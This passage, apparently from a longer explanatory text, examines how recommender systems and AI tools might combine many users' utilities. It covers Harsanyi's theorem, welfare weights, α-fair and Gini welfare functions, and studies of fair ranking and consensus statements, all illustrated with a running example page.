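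The same thing can happen with ordinary items. Suppose the A users barely care about the example page, and their utilities on a true common scale are 0.10 for P, 0.07 for R and 0 for Q, while the B users' utilities are as before. The true averages are 0.06 for P, 0.28 for R and 0.40 for Q. Rescaling multiplies the A users' utilities by ten and puts R first, although its true average is about 30% lower than Q's. Rescaling can also amplify noise. A user who values the three items at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 gets as much influence as someone who cares intensely, and if those values are estimates, the differences between them may be entirely error.

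*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) reports that Arrow, Sen and several others have criticised this kind of rescaling, which treats everyone's best outcome as equivalent, and everyone's worst. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of small gambles over $1, which matter more to a poor person than to a rich one. Defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal reply that rescaling treats people this way for the sake of fairness and makes no claim about what they feel. One person, one vote similarly gives voters equal weight without assuming that they all care equally about an election.

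The reply is persuasive when the stakes are low and the platform can't tell whether a user rates cautiously or just feels lukewarm, as with most films and songs. It is much weaker when the platform has good evidence that an item matters far more to some people than to others, because treating users equally then means ignoring that evidence.

The unit can also be set in other ways. Fleurbaey and Zuber would make an extra bit of consumption at the poverty line worth the same to everyone, which gives any person below the line priority over any person above it, at least when people are averse to risk. However, a feed has no obvious poverty line. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest difference a person can notice as one unit for everybody. Researchers on well-being use people's ratings of their own satisfaction. A platform could survey its users this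 way, but it would still have to assume that a 7 out of 10 means the same to an A user as to a B user.

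## Adding utilities and choosing the welfare weights

A platform with a common scale for its users' utilities still has to decide how to combine them. The usual choice is to add them up, and the best-known argument for this is John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem leads to a weighted sum but does not specify the weights, and on the example page, which item wins depends on them.

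### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about rankings of lotteries. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three premises, which for a recommender amount to these:

- Each user's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The shared ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If every user finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the shared ranking. If some user also finds it better, the shared ranking puts it higher. This condition is called *ex ante* Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

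*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states the four axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness means that any two lotteries can be compared. Transitivity means that if lottery A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is better than B and some other mix is worse. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the items' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

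Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give a proof that needs almost no mathematics, and a version of it works on the example page. Suppose the page can also stay blank, which is worth 0 to everyone, and compare two lotteries:

- R with a probability of 50%, and otherwise a blank page.
- P with a probability of 35%, Q with 30%, and otherwise a blank page.

An A user expects 0.35 from either lottery, and a B user expects 0.30 from either. Since every user is indifferent, the Pareto condition makes the shared ranking indifferent too. Write *W* for the value of an item in the shared objective, with a blank page at 0. The two lotteries then have equal expected values:

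0.5 × *W*(R) = 0.35 × *W*(P) + 0.30 × *W*(Q)

Doubling both sides gives *W*(R) = 0.7 × *W*(P) + 0.6 × *W*(Q). The value of R is therefore a weighted sum of an A user's utility and a B user's utility, and the same steps work for any other item. Group A's weight is *W*(P), the value of pleasing group A while group B gets nothing, and group B's weight is *W*(Q). *W*(P) must be positive because P is better than a blank page for A users and no worse for B users, and the same argument applies to *W*(Q) with the groups swapped. The premises don't determine the ratio of the two weights.

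An unweighted sum still depends on a choice of weights. The unit of each user's utility is arbitrary, so Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can build the weights into the users' utility scales and write the same objective as a plain sum.

Real systems won't meet the Pareto condition exactly, but the conclusion still holds approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) lets the shared objective score an item below another that no user prefers to it, by at most ε. The objective then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum for every item. For instance, if the shortfall is at most 0.10, every item's score is within 0.05 of that sum.

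### Objections to the theorem

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better when people's total well-being is higher. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that he called the result "primarily a representation theorem". The theorem's utilities come from choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose users dislike risk, and their satisfaction is the square of their utility on the example page. An A user would trade R for a 70% chance of P, even though R gives them only 0.49 times as much satisfaction as P. Squaring the utilities puts P first, as the previous section showed, while the theorem's utilities favour R. John Weymark added that other numbers represent the same preferences equally well, and that with those numbers the shared objective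 is no longer a sum.

Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory. Earlier utilitarians never specified what would make one gain twice as large as another, so Harsanyi gave the word its first precise meaning. On this view, the dispute is a minor one about what the word means.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen more directly. They start with an observer who ranks outcomes that are certain by adding up people's well-being, and assume this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's premises. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, the observer's well-being numbers must then match the lottery-based utilities, except for the choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who accepts the premises must maximise a weighted sum of those same numbers, though the weights may be unequal.

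Whether this succeeds depends on the assumption about lotteries. In the example above, a planner who maximises expected satisfaction would replace R with a 60% chance of P for a group of A users (expected satisfaction of 0.60 against 0.49), although they all prefer R. Overruling a unanimous group about its own risks is a serious drawback of keeping the two scales separate. Platforms have a more basic problem because they rarely see users choose between lotteries, and the utilities they estimate from clicks may match neither scale.

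Peter Diamond objected in 1967 on grounds of fairness. If R is removed from the example page and the two groups get equal weight, P and Q tie at 0.50. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as always showing P. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both groups a chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism through Sen's work to a 1975 reply by Harsanyi. Harsanyi thought that welfare economists do not have the "special exemption from Bayesian rationality" mentioned in his title, and that social decisions should meet the same standards as individual ones. Another reply is to treat the unfairness as part of the outcome, so that getting nothing after a fair toss differs from getting nothing without one. The objection is weaker for a page that people visit daily, because a new toss at each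 visit gives each group its favourite about half the time.

People who value equality for its own sake can reject the proof at an earlier step. The lottery between R and a blank page leaves the two groups almost equally well off whichever outcome occurs, while the other lottery always leaves at least one group with nothing. Each user has the same expected utility under both lotteries, so the Pareto condition requires ranking the lotteries equally, but an egalitarian would prefer the first. Anyone who shares that judgment has a reason to use one of the curved welfare functions in the next section.

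The Pareto condition also causes trouble when users disagree about facts. Suppose the page shows R and the platform proposes a redesign that will replace it with either P or Q. The A users are 90% sure it will be P, and the B users are 90% sure it will be Q. Everyone expects 0.9 from the redesign, so everyone supports it. But either item will lower the average, from 0.66 to 0.60 or 0.40. Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people have authority over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. One remedy, which Nascimento also discusses, is to apply the condition only to lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. A platform can help more users agree on the probabilities by telling them what a change will do.

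More broadly, preferences may be the wrong thing to add up. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often can't compare options that serve different values, and needn't obey expected utility theory to be rational. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each system's role, such as what a good assistant does, and that the system follow these standards instead of maximising a combined preference. This seems right for questions like whether to show harassment at all, but it helps less with choosing between P, Q and R, because an agreed standard may allow all three when the page has room for only one.

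Incomplete preferences alone don't invalidate the theorem. Researchers can represent an undecided user by several possible utility functions and say that the user prefers one lottery to another only when all of these functions agree. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that, under the Pareto condition, every utility function behind the shared ranking is still a weighted sum of users' possible utility functions. But the condition lets a planner ignore some of these possible functions, even ones that all users share. Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by also requiring that if no user finds one lottery at least as good as another, the shared ranking must not place it at least as high.

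### Where the winner changes

Let *b* be group B's share of the total weight, with 1 − *b* for group A. The weighted scores on the example page are:

- P: 1 − *b*
- Q: *b*
- R: 0.7 × (1 − *b*) + 0.6 × *b* = 0.7 − 0.1*b*

P wins when *b* is below 1/3, R wins from 1/3 to 7/11 (about 64%), and Q wins above that.

The result changes in jumps. Raising *b* from 34% to 63% has no effect, but raising it from 63% to 64% replaces R with Q and lowers every A user's utility from 0.7 to 0. A platform that tunes weights gradually could therefore see no change for a long time and then a sudden loss for one group.

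Weights can nevertheless reach every efficient outcome if lotteries are allowed. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one group better off without making the other worse off. Each item can be plotted as a point, with an A user's utility on the horizontal axis and a B user's on the vertical axis. Lotteries add the lines between the points and everything those lines enclose, so the attainable outcomes form a shape without dents. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights, and maximising the sum means moving that line outwards as far as possible while it still touches the shape. At every efficient outcome, some such line touches the shape without cutting into it, and its slope gives weights under which no other outcome scores higher.

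Other outcomes may score equally high, though. Showing P and R half the time each gives A users 0.85 and B users 0.30, which is efficient. This mixture has the top score only when *b* is exactly 1/3, where it ties with P, R and every other mixture of the two. A platform that wants this mixture has to require it directly, for instance by guaranteeing group B a minimum utility, as a later section explains.

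Without lotteries, there may be an efficient outcome that no choice of weights selects. Suppose R were worth only 0.4 to A users and 0.5 to B users. Neither P nor Q is better for both groups, so R is efficient among the three items. But R's score is 0.4 + 0.1*b*, and for every value of *b*, either P or Q scores higher. If the page can rotate its items, missing R is no loss, because showing P 45% of the time and Q 55% gives both groups more than R does. If it has to make one permanent choice, such as a default setting or a single film for a shared screening, a weighted sum will never pick R as a compromise.

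### Ways to set the weights

Harsanyi had a second argument, which does lead to equal weights. In it, someone has to choose an item without knowing which user they will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. On the example page, this person has a 60% chance of being an A user. Their expected utility from an item is its average utility over users, so they choose R. Averaging over the log instead is like giving them a 70% chance of being an A user. Greaves accepts that the aggregation theorem alone establishes only a weighted sum. Equal weights also require the premise that it makes no difference which user is which, and a common unit of utility to make "equal" meaningful.

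| How the platform sets the weights | One B user counts for | Group B's share | Top item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally per person | 1 A user | 40% | R |
| Equally per group | 1.5 A users | 50% | R |
| Equally per group, after splitting A into two halves | 0.75 A users | 33.3% | P and R tie |
| Double weight for B users | 2 A users | 57% | R |
| Triple weight for B users | 3 A users | 67% | Q |

Equal weight per group protects small groups, but the outcome depends on how the platform draws the boundaries. Dividing the A users by age, for example, almost makes group B lose R, and dividing them into three groups would put P first, even though nobody's taste has changed. Equal group weights also give members of tiny groups a lot of influence. With groups of 98 and 2 users, each member of the small group would count as much as 49 members of the large one. Equal group weights make most sense when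 the groups are meaningful in their own right, such as a country's language communities, and much less when a clustering program creates them.

Weighting by need gives more weight to users who are worse off in other respects. B users might deserve double weight if they have nowhere else to find Q, while P is widely available online. But if B users get more out of Q because they lack alternatives, their utilities may already reflect this, and the extra weight would count it twice.

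A platform can also publicly choose to give some users more weight. A local news site might announce that residents of a flooded district count three times as much as other readers until the water recedes. Readers can see such a weight and object to it, although it is no more correct than the others.

Money is a convenient common unit, but using it gives some people more weight than others. Economists often measure a change by how much money they could take from each person afterwards while leaving that person as well off as before. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, discuss evidence that averaging these amounts implicitly favours people with high incomes. If an A user would pay $10 for P and a poorer B user would pay only $5 for an equally valued Q, adding up dollars gives group B 25% of the weight, and P wins. Echenique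 and Valenzuela-Stookey propose also looking at the median amount, which is less sensitive to extreme values and doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. The median violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition, so they justify it with a different condition, which is that if everyone would choose one option more often than another, society should too.

### Reading weights off an existing policy

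The same reasoning can be used to infer the weights from what a page shows. If the example page shows P, and its designers know the utilities in the table, they are acting as if group B's weight were at most 1/3. If it shows R, the implied weight is between 1/3 and 7/11. These inferences can be wrong if the utilities are wrong. For example, if each B user actually valued Q at 3.0, Q would average 1.20 with every person counted equally, so the page could show Q without favouring group B, even though the utilities in the table would suggest that it did.

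Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate these two explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. The programme ranked households in poor villages by a poverty score. Administrators randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000, so researchers can measure its effects. On average, the programme raised household consumption by about 16% and cut young children's sick days by 0.165 per child, with little effect on missed school days.

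The researchers first used 6,784 eligible households to estimate how much each kind of household gained from the transfer. They then looked for the weights that best explained the programme's ranking of 7,767 households, treating the value of helping a household as its welfare weight times its gain. The gain included a fixed amount for receiving the transfer at all. In 2023 they also surveyed 429 Mexican residents about whom such a programme should favour.

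| Household trait | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 revision | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

The ranking gave indigenous households much higher priority because the money raised their consumption more. But their implied weight was about 17% lower than that of other households, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 23% lower. If the programme had weighted all households equally, indigenous households' priority would have risen from 0.606 to 1.987 on a log scale, where 0 means no special treatment. Poorer, larger and less educated households, by contrast, received extra weight even after the researchers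 accounted for how much they gained.

The negative sign for indigenous households is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The main analysis counts percentage changes in consumption. When Björkegren and colleagues counted pesos instead, the implied weight turned positive, though it stayed small. In both versions, the ranking alone greatly exaggerates the favouritism. The method also has to assume that some traits, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much the household gains but not the weight the policy gives it. Without such an assumption, the data can't separate the two.

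Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) call this procedure a value audit in a later summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, and suggest that outside groups could run one without the policymaker's permission. To audit a recommender this way, outsiders would need a randomised test of a change to the ranking and a measure of users' gains other than the clicks the system already maximises, and they would rarely have either.

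In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) derive implied weights for classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as approved and rejected. They prove that for any set of decisions a classifier reaches by minimising its errors, there are welfare weights that would lead a planner with the same number of approvals to make the same decisions. Each person's implied weight is inversely proportional to what that person would gain from an approval, so an applicant who would gain twice as much as another gets half the weight.

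This is weaker evidence of a system's values than the PROGRESA estimates. With weights inverse to the gains, every approval adds the same amount to the total, so any other selection of the same size would have the same total. Hu and Chen's result on fairness constraints is more informative. They prove that tightening such a constraint, which often requires a classifier's error rates or approval rates to be similar across groups, can leave both groups worse off. No positive weights would make that outcome optimal while the better one was available. The implied weights don't reveal this problem because they are calculated with the number of approvals held fixed.

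### Fitting the weights to one user

In a personalised system, the user's own ratings can determine how much weight other users get. In *Tailored Recommendations*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2020) treat a recommendation as completing one person's unfinished ranking using other people's. They require the recommendation to keep every preference the user has already expressed and to follow the other users wherever they all agree. They prove that the only recommendations meeting both requirements come from "virtual guides". A virtual guide is a weighted sum of other users' utilities, with no negative weights, that reproduces all of the user's own ratings.

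Their example has five items, rated from 0 to 10:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 3 | 4 | 6 | ? | ? |
| User 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| User 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Only the guide that gives users 1 and 2 half the weight each fits the new user's three ratings. It predicts 7 for d and 4.5 for e, so it recommends d. Ordinary collaborative filtering weights the other users by how closely their ratings correlate with the new user's. User 2's correlation is zero, so user 1 alone determines the predictions, which are 3.33 for d and 6.33 for e. The system then ranks e above c, although both other users prefer c.

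A guide doesn't always exist. Suppose a new user on the example page rates a blank page 0, P 0.5 and R 0.65. Giving A and B users a weight of 0.5 each fits these ratings and predicts 0.5 for Q. If the user had rated R 0.2 instead, the fit would need a weight of −0.25 on B users, which would count their enjoyment against an item. Danan and colleagues also analyse a version that permits negative weights.

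More often there are too many guides. When Danan and colleagues delete some of the ratings in their example, a range of weights fits the rest. The system can then be cautious and recommend one item over another only where all the possible guides rank the two items the same way, which leaves many pairs unranked. Or it can select one guide and rank everything, but the top item can be c, d or e depending on the guide. A service with millions of users and a few dozen ratings from each would nearly always be in this position. Millions of people are also rarely unanimous, so requiring the system to follow unanimous preferences would seldom narrow the choice.

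## Giving priority to the users served worst

Raising a group's weight helps all its members, including those the page already serves well. A platform may instead want a gain to count for more when it goes to a poorly served user, whatever their group. To do this, it can transform each user's utility with a function that flattens as utility rises, then add up the results.

### From the sum to maximin

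A single parameter, α, is enough to describe a whole family of such welfare functions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, report that any welfare function satisfying six desirable axioms belongs to it. For utilities *u*ᵢ and welfare weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1, the family is:

*W* = (Σ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

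At α = 0, this is the ordinary weighted average. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but as α approaches 1, the result approaches the geometric average, which ranks items by the product of users' utilities. Economists call this product the Nash product, after John Nash. As α grows without limit, the function approaches maximin, which ranks items by the lowest utility alone.

The parameter α sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to a worse-served user. A small gain for a user at 0.2 counts 4^α times as much as the same gain for a user at 0.8. The two gains count equally when α = 0, and the first counts twice as much when α = 0.5, four times as much when α = 1 and sixteen times as much when α = 2. Notation varies between papers, and *Optimal Voting* (2026), which uses the family to choose voting rules, works with the exponent 1 − α instead. All the values below are for α.

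Suppose 75 of the example page's 100 users now belong to group A and 25 to group B, so B has 25% of the weight.

| α | P | R | Q | Top item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.250 | P |
| 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.157 | P |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.674 | 0.063 | R |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0 | 0.674 | 0 | R |
| ∞ (maximin) | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | R |

R becomes the optimal choice once α exceeds about 0.27. If group B had the 30% weight it had in the original log, an α of 0.11 would be enough. Choosing R lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.675, a price of fairness of 10%.

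The threshold depends heavily on P being worth exactly 0 to group B. If P were worth 0.1 to a B user, α would have to reach about 0.56 before R ranked first. When α is 1 or more, an item worth exactly 0 to any user scores 0, however much everyone else likes it.

The switch from P to R is abrupt only because the page always shows the same item. If the page can rotate items, and the platform applies the curve to each user's average over time, the best mix changes gradually as α rises. At α = 0.27 the page shows P two-thirds of the time and R one-third. At α = 1 it shows P one time in six, which gives A users 0.75 and B users 0.50. Under maximin it shows R ten times out of eleven and Q once, so everyone gets 0.64. A platform that wants a mix can use a curve to get one, since a weighted sum selects a mix only when there is a tie.

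*When to Ask a Question* (2026), which applies the family to the answers of generative AI tools, measures welfare over the outcomes people actually get, not over their expected outcomes. By that measure, no mix of items beats the best single item, because each visitor still gets only one. This measure seems right for someone who asks a single question, while the average over time seems right for a page that people open every day.

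### How curvature differs from a group weight

Suppose 10 of the 75 A users get nothing from P. Raising group B's weight reduces these ten users' influence because they are in group A. A curved function gives priority to both them and the B users. If the page showed Q instead, the A users would get nothing. The curved function would then give them priority, while the extra weight for group B would still reduce their influence.

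Group weights and curvature also have different effects when a platform pushes them too far. Once group B's weight passes 64%, Q comes first and every A user gets nothing. If the page has to choose one item, no value of α puts Q first, because Q scores below R at every α. Curvature also needs no group labels, which a platform may not have or may not be allowed to use. But it can only respond to the utilities it receives, so it doesn't help silent users who are missing from the data or B users whom the system wrongly records as satisfied.

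### Comparing whole distributions

A platform that doesn't want to commit to one value of α can instead plot the generalised Lorenz curve, which is the running total of users' utilities, added from the worst served to the best served. With 75 A users and 25 B users, the 25 worst-served users have a total of 0 under P and 15 under R. R's total stays higher until the 75th user, where both totals are 50, but P's final total is higher, at 75 compared with 67.5. Because the curves cross, welfare functions can rank P and R differently.

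With the original 60 A users and 40 B users, R's curve stays above P's and ends at 66, compared with 60 for P. One distribution Lorenz-dominates another when its curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. Every welfare function that rises with each user's utility and gives priority to low utilities ranks the dominant distribution higher, so we can choose R over P here without settling on a value of α.

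The better-known Gini index also comes from a Lorenz curve, but one whose values are divided by the total. It runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. Minimising it can make every user worse off. For example, an item worth 0.3 to every user has a Gini index of 0, although R would give each of them at least twice as much.

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, apply this idea to recommenders that serve both users and creators. They call a set of rankings fair if no alternative raises one side's Lorenz curve without lowering the other's somewhere. A creator's utility here is exposure, meaning how often users are likely to see the creator's items. Maximising a curved function of both sides' utilities always produces a fair set of rankings, but varying α doesn't produce every fair set.

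In *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, Do and Usunier (2022) use generalised Gini welfare functions to find the remaining fair sets of rankings. These functions sort utilities from lowest to highest and multiply them by weights that fall with rank. With weights of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.01, R scores 33.2 on the 75–25 page and P scores 28.5. Do and Usunier prove that strictly falling weights always give a fair set of rankings, and that every fair set is optimal for some non-increasing weights.

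The weights are also easier to explain than α. One version gives weight ω to the total utility of, say, the worst-served quarter of users and 1 − ω to everyone's total. On the example page, R scores highest once ω exceeds one-third. Adding the same constant to all users' utilities can change the ranking under α but never changes a Gini ranking. The method still needs a common zero and unit to identify who is worst off.

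### Ranking for users and creators together

A creator's exposure depends on what every user sees, so a system can't produce one user's ranking without considering the others'. Do and colleagues handle this by adjusting all the rankings over repeated rounds. The system starts with the ranking that is best for each user. It then calculates how much welfare would rise if each user or creator had slightly more utility. The increase is largest for those who have least. Next, it re-sorts every user's items by a score that combines the item's value to the user with the creator's need for exposure. It mixes the new rankings with the old ones, so that each is shown with some probability, and repeats the process. Each round takes only one sort per user.

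They tested the method on the listening histories of about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm, with the 2,500 most popular items. Raising α for users reduced inequality among them but lowered their total utility. When the Gini index of creator exposure was 0.5 or less, the method gave users more total utility than three rival methods did. One rival, which made an item's exposure proportional to its total value to users, produced some rankings that were worse for both users and creators. Another rival, which penalises the standard deviation of exposure, did better when the researchers measured inequality by standard deviation instead.

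A second test shows that strong priority can greatly reduce total utility. Do and colleagues built a friend-recommendation task from the follower links of 13,000 Twitter users, in which each person both receives recommendations and appears in other people's. Moving from the sum to α = 6 raised the combined utility of the worst-served tenth from 120 to 280, but it cut the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400, a drop of more than 60%. Only a very strong commitment to equality would justify losing about 10,600 units overall so that the worst-served tenth could gain 160. Milder values of α reduced the total less, and over much of the range the method still helped the worst served with a smaller loss of total utility than a direct penalty on inequality did.

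Do and Usunier's version is harder to compute because sorting creates kinks where the function has no slope. They smooth the kinks and reduce the smoothing as the calculation proceeds. Their method took 5,000 iterations on the Last.fm data, compared with 1,000 for the earlier method, and 50,000 compared with 5,000 on film ratings from 15,000 MovieLens users. It gave the worst-served quarter and half of users more utility at the same level of creator inequality. They expected this, since their method maximises exactly what they measured. Both papers treat estimated preferences as users' true preferences, so neither shows that real users became better off.

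*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) applies the approach to dating, where a match requires both people to say yes. Tomita and Yokoyama count cases of envy, in which one user would get more matches from another's place in the recommendations. On data from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating service, maximising the sum gave 111.4 expected matches and 765 cases of envy. Maximising the Nash product gave 90.4 expected matches, about 19% fewer, and 45 cases of envy.

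The number of matches lost depends on how similar people's tastes are. In simulations with independent tastes, the Nash product lost almost none (136.0 matches against 136.4). When people mostly agreed on who was attractive, it lost 12%, because fairness then meant showing popular people less often. Tomita and Yokoyama also tested values of α between 0 and 1 on a speed-dating dataset with about 275 people on each side, using a faster approximate method. The sum produced 160 matches and 8,460 cases of envy, α = 0.8 produced 149 matches and 376 cases, and the Nash product produced 132 matches and 35 cases. Going from the sum to α = 0.8 therefore removed most of the envy and lost 11 matches, while going on to the Nash product lost another 17. These figures understate the loss because the approximate sum wasn't close to the maximum. A simpler matching method reached 180 matches on the same data.

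### One user who is hard to please

Maximin is the function in the family most vulnerable to a single user's preferences, because one person can decide the outcome. Suppose the 75–25 page gains one more user, who gets 0.05 from R, and a new item that gives everyone 0.10. Maximin replaces R with the new item, so one person gains 0.05 and the other hundred lose 0.5 or 0.6 each. Every function in the family with α below about 7.7, including the Nash product, keeps R.

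*Equity by Design?* (2026) encounters the same problem in personalised recommendation. It measures each consumer's result as a share of the best result they could get, and maximises the lowest share while guaranteeing each producer some exposure. The paper describes this objective as sensitive to outliers and computationally demanding, and considers the average share as an alternative.

Estimation error makes this problem worse. If 1,000 users all get 0.6 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be around 0.28. Maximin would then reorganise the page for someone who only looks badly served. Protecting the worst-served tenth, as a generalised Gini function can, averages out much of this error. Applying maximin to groups, as a training method in a later section does, also averages out much of it, but misses badly served people in groups that do well on average.

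### Choosing statements that a group can accept

Bakker and colleagues tested this family of welfare functions on people instead of stored ratings. They recruited 3,211 participants in Britain, placed them in small groups, and asked them to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 candidate consensus statements from each group's opinions. A reward model used each member's written opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each statement. A welfare function combined these predictions into a score for each statement, and the system showed the group the statement with the highest score.

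When the welfare function was a plain average, participants preferred the selected statements to those from the same model without the selection step, though by a modest margin. They also preferred the selected statements to the best-liked opinion written by another member 65% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, everyone in the group at least mildly agreed with a selected statement in 41% of rounds.

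Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen by the average, the Nash product and maximin, and none of the three did better on its own measure. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by the average had higher minimum agreement than those chosen by maximin, which is meant to maximise it. The researchers suggest that the average already favoured statements with broad appeal. Another possible reason is that the least satisfied member is hard to identify reliably from the reward model's scores. The model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, which show how much more that person likes one than the other, but not directly how satisfied they are.

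*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) prioritizes the worst-served person while generating a statement, by searching over possible continuations of the text. For each participant, it measures how improbable the statement is under a language model given that participant's opinion, then scores the statement by the worst result. These results measure how well the statement fits a model's predictions about each person, so they don't show whether the participants would be more satisfied.

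### Whether people prefer sums or products

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for each group. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

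In cases like this, where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only numbers chose the option with the highest product in 54% of answers and the one with the highest sum in 17%. With charts, between 67% and 76% of answers matched the product rule. Participants also preferred the option with the highest product to the one favored by maximin. They preferred it to the option favored by a sum with an inequality penalty as well, at every penalty size where that option was different.

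The results are good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for multiplication specifically. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, so many were probably struggling with the numbers. The word "compromise" may also have steered participants towards options that everyone could accept. The two rules also often agree in practice. Moore and colleagues found that they differed in 0.7% of cases in a large dataset of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, though in 15% of cases in another dataset.

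The product also depends on the starting point from which savings are counted. If every group had already saved $100 under an earlier scheme and the researchers included that amount, the products would be 101 × 201 × 201, or about 4.1 million, for the unequal proposal and 151 × 151 × 151, or about 3.4 million, for the equal one. The unequal proposal would then have the larger product, although the groups face the same choice.

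### Utilities without a zero

Preference data usually don't determine the zero point of each person's utility scale. In the standard model of comparisons, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their utilities, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a rule scores each answer from users' utilities for that answer, and must rank answers the same way whatever constant is added to each user's utilities, it has to rank them by a weighted sum of those utilities.

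The main idea of the proof is that the rule can't use levels, so it can evaluate a switch from one answer to another only by what each type of user gains or loses. Evaluating two switches in a row must also give the same result as evaluating the combined switch. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the gains and losses meets both requirements. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived the sum from a similar assumption in 1977, but their assumption was a view about what people can meaningfully compare, whereas here it follows from the form of the data.

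As the section on common scales showed, adding 1 to each B user's utilities doesn't change which item has the highest average, but it makes maximin switch from R to P. The Nash product also switches, because after the addition it is 1.00 for P and 0.86 for R on the 75–25 page. This is a strong reason not to apply either rule to a reward model's raw scores.

A platform can still give priority to the badly served by supplying the missing zero point for each user's utilities. Shirali and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover rules that also use a person's utilities for other answers. One such rule subtracts each user's utility for some reference outcome, which cancels any constant added to that user's utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between the two options on offer. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language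 models act in games such as Chicken, subtracts each player's lowest payoff before multiplying the results.

However, the choice of reference point can determine which item is selected. A random choice among P, Q and R gives A users 0.57 on average and B users 0.53. R is the only item that leaves both groups better off than that, so the product selects it. But if the reference is a page that already shows P, any change that helps group B makes group A worse off, so P remains the selected item. A platform that uses its current ranking as the baseline therefore protects the users that ranking favours. The random baseline also has a weakness, because it depends on what is in the catalogue. Adding ten near-copies of P would raise the A users' baseline to 0.90, and R would then count as a loss for them.

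A baseline also doesn't show how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Both produce a 50–50 result, but a rule that favours broad appeal should treat them differently. In principle, slightly richer questions can tell them apart.

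One such question is whether a user would rather see an item or a blank page. The answers would let the platform set each user's zero at the value of a blank page. It would still assume that a blank page is equally bad for everyone, which is doubtful if A users can easily find P elsewhere but B users have no other source of Q.

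## Combining rankings when only the order is known

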